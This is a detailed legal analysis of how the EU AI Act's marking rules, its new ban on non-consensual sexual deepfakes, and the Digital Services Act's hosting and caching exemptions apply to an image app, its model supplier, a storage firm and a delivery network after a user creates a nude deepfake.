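The delivery network in failure C has not breached Article 50. According to the European Commission, companies that only disseminate or transmit other people's AI content are not deployers. The Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve marks, but an authority can't fine them for failing to do so. The storage firm kept the marked file exactly as it received it, and the developer and the platform supplied a model, not a system, so the app company is the only one left that could have breached the article.

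The app company's best defence is that every picture left the platform with a valid mark, and that Article 50 contains no separate duty to preserve one. On this view, the provider is not responsible for what happens to the file later, just as it would not be if a stranger took a screenshot.

This defence is weak for two reasons. First, "output" naturally means what the app gives its user, and the app company chose to compress the pictures before anyone opened the link. The marked version stayed in the bucket, where the public never saw it. Second, the app company relied on metadata alone. Compression is clearly a common alteration, so a solution that fails as soon as a delivery network compresses a picture is hard to call robust. If the Commission is right about metadata, the app company was in breach even before it switched compression on.

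Cost is unlikely to be a defence. Article 50 takes the costs of implementation into account, but the Commission judges technical feasibility objectively, not by one company's resources. Where a delivery network has a setting that preserves the mark, as Cloudflare does for Content Credentials, using it costs very little. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and a court could read "output" more narrowly.

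The repair is easy because the marked originals are still in the bucket. The app company can turn on preservation or turn off compression, then purge the delivery network's copies so it fetches the originals again. The company should also add a second mark, such as a watermark, and test the result by downloading a picture through a public link and running the detection tool on it.

The app gets no transition period because it launches in January 2027. Older services had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and nobody has to mark pictures generated before 2 August 2026.

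Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. If the app company has a turnover of €4 million, it could be fined at most €120,000.

### What the new ban covers

Marking a picture does not affect whether it is legal, so even a perfect mark would not make the picture in failure A lawful. The July amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5. One concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, and is made without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent. It leaves room for defences in national law, for example for police investigations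 and authorised safety testing.

The first prohibition has limits that matter for failure A. The European Union's recitals to the amendment list the intimate parts, including the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. They exclude cartoonish images and realistic images of partial nudity that show no intimate part. A picture of the woman in underwear could be humiliating and unlawful under other rules without falling under the ban. The ban also doesn't cover brightening an existing nude photograph, but it does cover removing more of the clothing.

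Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions in the new Article 5(1a). A company breaches the ban in any of these ways:

- It places a system on the market, or puts one into service, for the purpose of making such material.
- It does so with a system that foreseeably and repeatably makes such material without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
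- As a deployer, it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

An app that advertises "undressing" photographs falls under the first of these. General image apps are more likely to have trouble with the second, because a model that can draw people can often draw them naked. The amendment allows companies to develop this ability, but a provider that markets a system with it needs safeguards.

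The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, detecting abuse and letting people report it. The safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing the material. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get round them. In addition, the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

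### Who breached the ban in failure A

If the picture shows the woman naked, it falls within the ban. The app company is the system's provider, so it is the most likely to be in breach. Its app wasn't built to make such pictures, so the case depends on whether the outcome was foreseeable and what safeguards the app had. The outcome was foreseeable, because users can upload photographs of real people and describe changes, and people have misused such tools for years. One picture does not show that the outcome was also reproducible, so an authority would probably repeat the request with other photographs.

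If ordinary requests produce sexual deepfakes, the app company has almost certainly breached the ban. If the man used an obscure trick to get past a modern filter, and the company closed the gap promptly after learning of it, there may be no breach. Cases in between will depend largely on testing records, because the company has to demonstrate that its safeguards work.

The app company can't easily excuse itself by pointing to the model. Article 5(1a) refers to the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities", so the company is responsible for a model that it didn't train and can't inspect. Every picture passes through the company's software before reaching the storage bucket, so the company can check pictures there even if the platform checks them too. A platform's abuse monitoring might look mainly for child sexual abuse material and let a sexualised picture of an adult through.

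The developer has probably not breached the ban, because it supplied a model and the ban covers systems. This would change if it also offered an image generator under its own name. The boundary is less clear for an API that bundles a model with filters. In its transparency guidelines, the Commission treats an image application as a system when customers can use it directly "without the need for modifications or additional components". A bare API needs an app around it, which suggests that it is not a system.

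The platform is in a similar position. It runs the model but doesn't decide what the app is for, so it is not a deployer. If it gives customers a web page that turns prompts into pictures, that page is much closer to a finished image generator. The company whose name is on the page could be its provider, with the same need for safeguards.

The man who made the picture has probably not breached Article 5 either. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, describes the ban as extending to intentional use. This is right for deployers, but the man isn't a deployer because he acted privately. Criminal law may still punish him, and the amendment expressly allows this. A newspaper that uses the app for ordinary illustrations does not breach the ban either, even if the app's safeguards are inadequate or the newspaper gets a nude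 picture by accident, because it was not trying to make one.

### Open models, hosts and the draft guidelines

The Commission published draft guidelines on how the ban applies the day it took effect, and they are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The draft isn't binding and may change, so the amendment and its recitals are a firmer basis for judging the harder cases.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. Releasing only the weights probably falls outside the ban because weights alone aren't a system. Someone who builds a "nudify" app on them is the app's provider and breaches the ban. Open-source systems are not exempt, but under the recitals, how far a provider must correct misuse depends partly on how the system was released, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (October 2026) asked the EU to extend the ban to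 the misuse of open-weight models.

The recitals explaining the ban don't mention storage, hosting or delivery companies. The ban prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and renting out a server or storage bucket is not one of these acts. A cloud firm would therefore not breach Article 5 merely by hosting a customer's undressing app. The ban applies only to the tools, so the Digital Services Act and other law govern the removal of pictures already made, such as the one in failure A.

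### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. As with marking, the lower of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized companies and the higher to large ones. The app company with a turnover of €4 million could pay up to €280,000, while a group with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million. Small mid-cap companies, the size class just above medium-sized, get the lower limit for marking failures but not for breaches of the ban.

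According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems whose maker also developed the model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The app fits neither category, so the woman in failure A should complain to the national authority. The Commission adds that people can also enforce the ban directly in court, so she could ask a court to act against the app company without waiting for a regulator.

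## Whether an AI output counts as the user's content

National law determines who is liable to the woman in failure A for the picture of her, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) exempts some companies from liability for information that comes from other people. The app company can rely on that exemption only if the picture counts as its user's information rather than its own.

### Mere conduit, caching and hosting

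The exemptions cover three kinds of "intermediary service", which Article 3 of the DSA defines:

- A mere conduit transmits information provided by a recipient of the service over a communication network, or gives access to such a network. Internet access providers are the usual example.
- A caching service also transmits information provided by a recipient. On the way it stores the information automatically and temporarily, solely to make onward transmission to other recipients more efficient.
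- A hosting service stores information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service.

A recipient is any person or company that uses the service. The DSA's preamble gives content delivery networks as an example of caching, and cloud computing, web hosting and file storage as examples of hosting.

A company that carries or stores information is protected from liability only if a recipient of its service provided that information. Under the preamble, the exemptions do not cover information that the company itself supplies, including anything developed under its editorial responsibility. A hosting service must also meet conditions on what it knows and how quickly it acts.

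A company outside the exemption isn't automatically liable. The woman would still have to show that the company infringed her rights under national law. But the app company could no longer use the DSA to avoid liability by showing that it knew nothing about the picture and removed it promptly once she complained.

### Why the picture looks like the app company's own

The man in failure A gave the app a photograph and a prompt, and both are plainly information he provided. The model made the picture he got back, and he first saw it when the app showed it to him, so it is odd to say that he provided it to the app.

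Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who use text generators request information through prompts but "can hardly be said to provide this information", because the model produces the text (quoted in Lorente and Gardhouse, *Between search and platform*, 2026). Hacker and colleagues also draw on the EU Court of Justice's 2011 judgment in *L'Oréal v eBay*, which held that a marketplace could lose the hosting exemption by leaving its neutral position, for example by helping to promote sellers' offers. They reason that a service that writes the content itself interferes far more than one that promotes it.

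The purpose of the exemption supports this argument. In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholars Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo explain that intermediaries got special treatment because, unlike publishers, they lack editorial control over what passes through them. A service that creates content would in effect be a content provider, which the exemption was never meant to protect.

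Failure A is an especially hard case for the app company. The uploaded photograph was ordinary and the prompt contained no picture, so the app's software added everything that makes the image unlawful, although it did so at the man's request.

### The user who prompts and chooses

The app company could reply that the man asked for this picture. He chose the woman, described the change, could reject a result and try again, and sent the link to other people. The company could also argue that an image model is only a more capable drawing program, and that nobody blames the maker of a drawing program for what its customers draw.

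The reply is a good reason to hold the man liable but a weaker reason to exempt the app company, because the DSA exemption depends on who provided the information, and more than one person can be to blame for it. The comparison with a drawing program also fails, because a person who draws makes every line and the program's maker usually never holds a copy. An image app turns one sentence into a detailed picture, most of which the user did not specify, and then stores it. Picking the best of four such pictures is more like choosing from a catalogue than supplying a picture.

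The reply becomes stronger as the user contributes more. If someone uploads a photograph and the app only brightens it, the result is still that person's photograph. The DSA does not distinguish this case from failure A. A sensible test would be whether the unlawful part came from the user or the app. If a user uploads an illegal picture and the app sharpens it, the illegality came from the user, whereas in failure A it came from the app's output.

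The hosting definition also requires that storage take place at the recipient's request, which is easier for the app company to show. The app saves every image automatically, without an explicit request from the user. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that an implied request is enough, since the preamble mentions a "direct request" only when it discusses platforms that spread information to the public. Someone who uses an app with a picture library presumably wants it to keep the pictures. But the definition still requires the user to have provided the information.

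### Applying the DSA for its results

Bassini and Palumbo concede that generative AI fits the DSA badly, but they would still apply the DSA or a special regime modelled on it. They call this a "stick-and-carrot" approach. Providers would take on the DSA's duties, such as assessing systemic risks, publishing information about moderation and dealing with reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in spotting illegal content. In return, they would get the DSA's exemption from liability, with AI output treated like a user's post.

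Their main reason is a gap in the AI Act. Its rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models before anyone builds them into an app, but some dangers arise in the app itself. For example, a chatbot that encourages self-harm may need to show warnings in its interface or end a conversation, and a safer model can't provide these safeguards. They also find it paradoxical that the DSA's duties would cover a chatbot inside a large social network but not the same chatbot offered on its own.

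Since Bassini and Palumbo wrote in April 2026, the July amendment to the AI Act has filled part of this gap by requiring whoever markets the finished system to have safeguards against sexual deepfakes.

The liability exemption is harder to defend than the duties. It would leave the woman in failure A without a claim against the app company for anything that happened before the company learned of the picture, although that company was best placed to stop it. The heaviest duties also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a small image app would get the whole exemption and few duties beyond running a system for handling reports. Bassini and Palumbo count the benefit to small operators as an advantage, and they warn that the alternative is strict liability for what a "black box" produces. But a company without the exemption does not necessarily face strict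 liability, since national laws often require fault before a court awards damages.

### Prompts, search results or a new category

Lorente and Gardhouse of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, accept that outputs fail the hosting test, but point out that a chatbot also stores content that users provide. ChatGPT keeps prompts so that users can return to a conversation, and it stores "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that paying customers build with their own instructions and files. ChatGPT is therefore a hosting service for prompts and custom GPTs, even if it isn't one for its answers.

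The same reasoning makes the image app a hosting service for the prompts and photographs it keeps in users' accounts, so Article 16 of the DSA requires it to give people a way to report illegal material. In practice, the app company would be foolish to accept reports about uploaded photographs but refuse reports about the pictures made from them.

The app may also be an "online platform", a type of hosting service with further duties, depending on whether it spreads users' information to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse think that sharing a ChatGPT conversation by link does not count as doing so, because strangers cannot find the conversation through a directory or feed. The image app's links work in much the same way. A public gallery would bring the app much closer to being an online platform, although small companies are exempt from most of the additional duties.

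Beatriz Botero Arcila, whose 2023 article both papers discuss, started from the DSA's definition of a search engine, which allows results in any format, so a chatbot that answers in sentences could qualify. Botero Arcila also noted that search engines don't clearly belong to any of the three categories of intermediary service, and suggested that hosting is the closest. This approach works for a chatbot that finds information on the web, but it doesn't help the company behind an image app, because the app generates pictures rather than finding them.

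Ershad Tavanadoost's student thesis, *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), concludes that reinterpreting the old categories is not enough, because generative services pass information on, process it and create it. The thesis proposes a new category, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries". Only the EU legislature could create this category, and the dispute would remain unresolved because the legislature would still have to decide whether the category came with an exemption.

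The better reading of the current text is that a newly generated picture is not the user's information. None of these scholars convincingly reads "provided by" to include it, and the most developed argument for the exemption is based on policy.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the class for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk that its service spreads illegal content or harms minors. OpenAI could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

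According to a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission lists ChatGPT with 159.1 million average monthly users. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that this figure counts only people who use the search function. The number has since grown to about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

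It is less clear whether the designation extends to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. The Commission had not published the text of its decision when it updated its list on 6 November.

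Designation imposes duties to manage risk, whoever wrote the harmful content. Even a broad designation would not determine who is liable for an answer, because the DSA's liability exemptions are separate and depend on where each piece of information came from.

The designation as a search engine does not establish that ChatGPT's answers are information provided by recipients. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service, and intermediary services handle information provided by recipients. But ChatGPT could be an intermediary because it stores prompts, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, and still be the source of its own answers. The DSA also does not specify which exemption a search engine gets. The Council, which represents the member states, had wanted to list search engines separately and give them the exemption for caching, but the final law contains no such provision.

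The Commission classed Reddit and Roblox as online platforms because their users spread third-party content to the public, according to the press release reprinted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Classing ChatGPT as a platform for its answers would have implied that these were third-party content too, The Next Web notes, and the Commission avoided doing so. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, similarly described ChatGPT in the same outlet as partly a search engine, partly a platform and partly something like a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for the last of these.

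*The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, which Bassini wrote for Il Sole 24 Ore after the designation, describes the same tension. Search engines generally point to what others have written, whereas a chatbot composes most of its output. It is hard to draw the line between compiling other people's material and doing editorial work.

### Grok and the pictures on X

The image app makes a picture and leaves it to the user to spread it. In late 2025 and early 2026, however, users of the social network X could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, and the results appeared on the same platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were generated and spread this way.

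On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation against X into whether it properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X may also have had to send the Commission a special risk report before it introduced them.

According to Vergnolle, the investigation was still open in early December, and the Commission's November list shows no preliminary findings about Grok. In preliminary findings, the Commission tells a company which breaches it suspects. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system.

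Bassini and Palumbo note that the Commission may be able to act against a platform that integrates a generative system, but not necessarily against the system itself. A Commission source quoted by Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is.

The Commission can finish its investigation without deciding whose content the pictures were, because X's duty to manage risk covers illegal content from any source. A court hearing a victim's claim might have to decide, and its answer could differ for two identical pictures on the same page. If a user makes a picture elsewhere and uploads it, it is the user's information and X is a host. If Grok posts the picture in a reply and Grok is part of X's service, X has published its own output. If xAI is treated as a separate company that uses X's service,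 the picture is xAI's information and X may again be a host, but the DSA's hosting exemption does not apply if xAI acts under X's authority or control.

Victims do not depend on the DSA alone. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes parallel investigations by data protection authorities, including Ireland's, into whether the companies used people's photographs unlawfully.

### What the courts have decided

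German courts have started to hold AI operators responsible for outputs, though in cases about copyright and reputation rather than the DSA's definitions.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible because they had produced the outputs. It reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and run the models, which determined the content of the answers. The judgment was open to appeal when it was issued.

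The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), relying on a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the court found four kinds of infringement involving six sample songs. One kind was reproducing the songs and communicating them to the public through Suno's outputs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. This is also a first-instance judgment.

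The Munich court also held that the model contains copies of the songs, and compared it to a compressed image or music file. An English court had reached the opposite conclusion about another model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. If the Munich court is right, a user who gets a known song out of a model is retrieving a copy the company already held, and it is very hard to say the user provided it.

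In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI over a post from Grok's account on X, which said that Campact, a German campaign organisation, was funded with taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own, although software had written it. The injunction is provisional, and a full hearing could lead to a different result.

OpenAI, Suno and xAI all ran services on models they had trained, so the courts never had to divide responsibility between a developer and an app company. Where the two are separate, the Munich court's reasoning would implicate the developer, because it relied heavily on who trained and designed the model. The Hamburg order would implicate the company whose name is on the service, because it depends on who published the statement.

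The Hamburg approach is the closer of the two to failure A. The woman's complaint is about her image and dignity, and the model altered a photograph the man supplied rather than reproducing a stored one. The app company ran the service, returned the picture and made it available through its own link. The company can argue that it published nothing until the man shared that link, whereas Grok posted publicly from its own account. That argument has some weight for the spread of the picture, but none for its creation.

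### One picture, two answers

Whether information is "provided by" a recipient depends on the service, because each company in the chain has its own recipients. The user is the app company's recipient. The app company is the storage firm's recipient, since it opened the account, pays the bills and sends the files. The storage firm doesn't need to know whether a person or a model made the files.

| Information | For the app company | For the storage firm |
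|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Provided by the user | Provided by the app company |
| Uploaded photograph | Provided by the user | Provided by the app company |
| Generated picture | Probably the app company's own | Provided by the app company |

The picture in failure A can therefore be both the app company's own content and, for the storage firm, information provided by a customer. The app company probably has no hosting exemption for it, but the storage firm does if it meets the conditions on knowledge and prompt action. The delivery network also receives the picture from the app company, so it can claim the caching exemption if it meets the conditions for that exemption.

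The managed model platform is harder to classify, because scholars have mostly debated public-facing chatbots and the platform sells to businesses. If a company that generates a picture cannot claim that its customer provided it, the platform may also lack an exemption, because its machines computed the picture. The cloud firm would be in a better position if the app company had rented bare servers and installed an open model itself. The firm would then be storing and running its customer's software, and the pictures would come from the customer.

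The platform keeps copies of outputs in its abuse-monitoring log for its own purposes, so it is hard to say that it stores them at the app company's request, even where the app company provided the prompt. A claim against the platform over these copies would still usually be weak, because the public never sees them.

In a white-label service, the builder can hardly claim that the seller provided a picture that the builder's own system generated. But users see only the seller's name on the picture's page, and under the Hamburg court's approach that would be a reason to hold the seller responsible, even if the seller argues that the picture came from the builder.

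## When a storage or delivery contractor becomes liable for what it holds

The storage firm can claim the hosting exemption for the picture in failure A, because its customer, the app company, provided the file. It can lose the exemption by ignoring a complaint or by playing too active a part in what happens to the file. The delivery network has a separate exemption, with conditions written for companies that keep only temporary copies.

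### What Article 6 protects against

Article 6 of the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022) exempts a hosting service from liability if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content and, where somebody claims damages, is also unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A service that has learned of the content is still exempt if it acts "expeditiously" to remove it or disable access to it. Illegal content means anything that breaches EU law or a member state's law that complies with EU law, so a sexual deepfake, a pirated song and a defamatory text all count.

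The exemption covers civil, criminal and administrative liability. It does not excuse a breach of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice held in its *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025.

A hosting service that loses the exemption can still dispute fault, causation and illegality under ordinary law, as the law firm Matheson points out in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*. A court can order even an exempt firm to end or prevent an infringement.

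### Knowledge, awareness and speed

Actual knowledge concerns a specific item. Any large storage firm knows that some of its customers keep illegal files, but under recital 22 of the DSA this general knowledge does not count. A firm usually gains actual knowledge through its own checks or through a complaint, which the DSA calls a notice. A notice is enough if it would let a diligent host recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

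Child sexual abuse material easily meets this test. Failure A is harder, because a realistic nude picture of an adult doesn't show whether she agreed to it. The woman's notice supplies that fact, since she is the person pictured and states that she never consented. If the app had shown her in underwear, the answer might depend on how a national court weighs her rights over her image, and her notice might not give the storage firm actual knowledge.

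Claims for damages have a lower threshold than prosecutions. According to van de Kerkhof's article on the exemption, *To Host or Not to Host*, awareness can rest on a broader set of circumstances than actual knowledge but can lead only to damages, while actual knowledge can also lead to criminal liability. Suppose the storage firm has upheld twenty notices in a month about one customer, all concerning sexual deepfakes. It does not know about a twenty-first picture, so a prosecution over that picture should fail. A victim claiming damages could argue that the customer's record made the illegality apparent. The firm would reply that it had only general awareness, but twenty similar complaints about one customer's storage are much more specific than that.

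The DSA does not define "expeditiously" in hours. Under its preamble, how fast a firm should respond depends on the type of content and the urgency, and it should act without delay where content involves a threat to someone's life or safety. For a sexual deepfake that strangers are opening, acting within a day seems defensible, while taking a week seems too long to defend. The response time is measured from when the firm learns of the picture, however long it has stored the file.

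A host can also lose the exemption through its relationship with the customer. Article 6 does not protect a firm whose customer acts under its authority or control, which could happen if a cloud group directed the business of an image app it owned. Under recital 20, a host also loses the exemption if it deliberately works with a customer to do something illegal, as a storage firm would if it advertised itself to makers of undressing apps. Offering encryption does not by itself count as deliberate collaboration.

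### The delivery network's separate exemption

The delivery network can claim the caching exemption in Article 5 if it does not modify the information, respects the conditions on access to it, follows the industry's usual rules for updating copies, and does not interfere with lawful tools that measure how people use it. It must also remove its copy promptly once it actually knows that the original has been removed from its source, or that a court or authority has ordered its removal.

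| | Storage firm (hosting) | Delivery network (caching) |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | The file, for as long as the customer wants | A temporary copy |
| What obliges it to act | Learning that the file is illegal | Learning that the original is gone or blocked, or that an authority has ordered this |
| Effect of a precise notice from the victim | Counts as actual knowledge | None, while the original is still online |
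| Must it run a system for notices? | Yes | No |

The delivery network can therefore remain exempt even after a fully documented complaint. This makes some sense, because if the network only purged its copy, it would fetch the picture from the bucket again when the next visitor requested it.

Compressing a file could count as modifying the information in it, which the rule forbids. Recital 21 permits technical changes that do not alter the integrity of the information, and the preamble also lists servers that adapt content among its examples of caching. A smaller file that shows the same picture should therefore be allowed. In failure C the compressed file has also lost its AI mark, so someone could argue that its integrity was altered. That argument would do little to help the woman in failure A, because her complaint is about what the picture shows.

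The DSA classifies each service case by case, by its technical functions rather than the company's usual business. A delivery network that also sells permanent storage is therefore a host for the files it stores.

### Losing the exemption through control

The DSA's exemptions protect neutral services. Under recital 18, a company loses them if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. The Court of Justice explained what knowledge and control mean in two judgments in the summer of 2026. Both concerned the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, the source of the DSA's exemptions.

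Coyote System, a French company, runs a driving aid whose users report what they see on the road. A French decree lets the authorities bar such services, for a limited time and in a limited area, from passing on messages that could reveal certain police operations. Coyote challenged the decree, arguing that it would in effect have to monitor everything its users sent. France's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether Coyote was a hosting service.

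A company controls information if its algorithm sets the conditions, manner and priority in which it passes that information on, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), a press release on the judgment of 16 June. Knowledge and control are independent grounds for losing the exemption from liability, so a company can lose it even if the process is fully automated and no employee reads a message. ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) adds that "mere categorisation and indexation" of information is not control. Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes another limit, which is that the Court referred to an algorithm that the company uses in its own interest or that of its service.

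The Court decided Coyote's case together with one brought by WebGroup Czech Republic and another Czech operator of pornographic websites, which objected to French age checks. The Czech operators' case was about which country may regulate a service. France could not apply a general criminal rule to websites established elsewhere in the EU, but it could take measures against individual services. Except in urgent cases, it first had to notify the European Commission and ask the service's home country to act. Under recital 38 of the DSA, an order to remove one picture does not in principle restrict a company's freedom to offer services across borders, so it does not need this procedure.

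The second judgment, of 16 July, was about whether Google knew what it was hosting. AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, had fined Google Ireland €750,000 in 2022 for YouTube videos (630 of them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore) that promoted online gambling. Italian law forbids such promotion. Google had agreed to share advertising revenue with the videos' creators after reviewing their channel's theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and those videos' metadata. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Multimedia platforms* (2026), this review gave Google specific knowledge of the essential content of a set of videos, so it could not claim to be an intermediary. The Italian court still has to check whether Google could reasonably have been unaware that the channel was mainly about gambling.

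The AGCOM ruling loosens the idea of specific knowledge, since Google did not have to know about each video. Coyote could reach much further, and it fits awkwardly with the DSA. The law firm Morrison Foerster observes in *European Digital Compliance* that the DSA's rules for platforms that rank content presuppose that those platforms are hosts. If every ranking algorithm amounted to control, the largest social networks would escape the DSA duties written for them, which cannot be what the legislature intended.

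Matheson offers a narrower reading that avoids this result. The Court cited its earlier *YouTube and Cyando* ruling, under which a platform can remain neutral while recommending videos that match a user's preferences. On Matheson's reading, the company loses the exemption only when its algorithm goes beyond basic recommendation and decides, in the company's own interest, what people see and in which order. This reading is more convincing, but national courts will have to decide for each service where basic recommendation ends.

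### Plain storage, filtered models and ranked galleries

Plain storage is the easy case. The storage firm's software chooses which disks hold a file and lists files by name or date, which is indexing at most. The app company decides who can open the files. The delivery network's software also does no more than indexing when it picks the server nearest to the visitor.

The firm's sales department is a more likely source of trouble. If the firm offered successful apps a share of its revenue, and its staff first looked through an app's most popular pictures and found mostly undressed women, it would be in much the same position as Google. *The hosting defence* (Cowper-Coles and Mountain, 2026) points out that an online platform counts as knowing what its review team learns, so the team must promptly tell the people who can remove content. The same applies here. Checking a new customer's payment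 card and company name does not carry this risk.

A managed model platform should be able to filter out sexual pictures of real people without weakening its claim to the exemption. The filter does decide in advance which pictures the customer will receive, which resembles the control in Coyote. But Article 7 of the DSA, which has no counterpart in the older directive, lets a company look for illegal content in good faith and with care without losing its exemption for that reason alone. Under Recital 26, courts should disregard such measures when they assess neutrality, though the tools should be reasonably accurate. Article 7 would not cover a feature that generates four pictures and returns the one its software scores as most attractive, because that feature serves the platform's commercial interest.

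Under Article 7, the storage firm can scan buckets for known abuse images without becoming less neutral. If it finds an illegal picture, however, it then knows about the picture and has to act. The article is less useful to the platform, because it does not give the exemption to a company that lacks it for a reason other than scanning, and the platform may lack it because its own machines computed the picture.

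If the app company opens a public gallery, it probably has no exemption for the pictures its own app generated, however it arranges them. Ranking matters more for photographs that users uploaded, or for an independent gallery that collects pictures made with several apps. Showing the newest first or sorting by tag is indexing. But if the software promotes whatever keeps visitors on the page longest, the owner is exercising control in its own interest and may lose the exemption for every picture in the ranking. Under *YouTube and Cyando*, the owner can probably still suggest pictures based on a visitor's tastes without losing the exemption.

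None of this affects the underlying storage firm, because its exemption depends on its own conduct. Under recital 13, a cloud service that only provides a website's infrastructure does not itself spread the website's content to the public.

### Duties that apply to exempt companies too

The DSA's other duties do not depend on liability. A storage firm that would win any lawsuit still has to comply with them.

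Under Article 16, every hosting service, whatever its size, must let anyone report illegal content electronically. The form must make it easy to include an explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. Reports of child sexual abuse material need no name. The host must confirm receipt, decide carefully and in good time, and tell the sender what it decided. If it removes content, it generally has to tell its customer why.

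Article 9 covers orders to act against specific illegal content, and Article 10 covers orders to hand over information about specific customers. Both also apply to the delivery network. Neither article gives anyone the power to issue an order; that power must come from other national or EU law. The articles specify what an order must contain at minimum, such as reasons and an exact web address, and require the company to tell the authority what it has done in response.

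An Article 10 order covers only information that a company has already collected for its service and that it controls. The storage firm can identify the app company, its customer, but does not know who the man in failure A is. An order to identify him has to go to the app company, whose database links each picture to an account.

A German draft law of April 2026 may make such orders easier to get. According to Morrison Foerster, it would let victims of certain online offences ask a court to order platforms, hosting services and internet access providers to disclose user data, preserve evidence and, where necessary, suspend accounts. That list of providers does not appear to include delivery networks that only cache files.

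**Suspected crimes.** Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform law enforcement when it learns of something suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The preamble's examples include child sexual abuse, human trafficking and terrorism. A sexual deepfake of an adult would not usually meet this threshold by itself, but it could if the man had sent threats with it. The service would almost certainly have to report a sexual deepfake of a seventeen-year-old.

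**Monitoring.** Article 8 forbids authorities to impose a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity, but authorities can still require a company to look for something specific. In Coyote, the Court restated that a host can be ordered to remove content identical or similar to something a court has already found illegal. The French ban was narrow enough that software could apply it without anyone reading the messages. A court could therefore order the storage firm to block further copies of the woman's picture. If the firm used an exact fingerprint, it would miss compressed or cropped copies.

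Simkins points out that companies that lose the exemption through control also lose the protection of Article 8. National law could then require the owner of a ranked gallery to check every picture, which could matter more to the owner than any single lawsuit.

### Why the storage firm may only be able to close the account

Under recital 27 of the DSA, victims of illegal content should, where possible, settle the matter without involving intermediaries, and the person who provided the content should answer for it. If an intermediary must be involved, requests should generally go to the company with the technical and operational ability to act against the specific item. Recital 51 applies the same principle to notices, and a host that cannot remove the specific item should tell the person who complained.

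The app company can look up the link in its database and delete one file. The storage firm may see only a bucket with hundreds of thousands of files under random names, perhaps encrypted with a key that the app company holds. The public link may not reveal which file it leads to. The firm's staff may have no procedure for deleting a customer's individual files, but they can always block the bucket or suspend the account. Either step would take down every user's pictures, nearly all of them lawful, to remove one.

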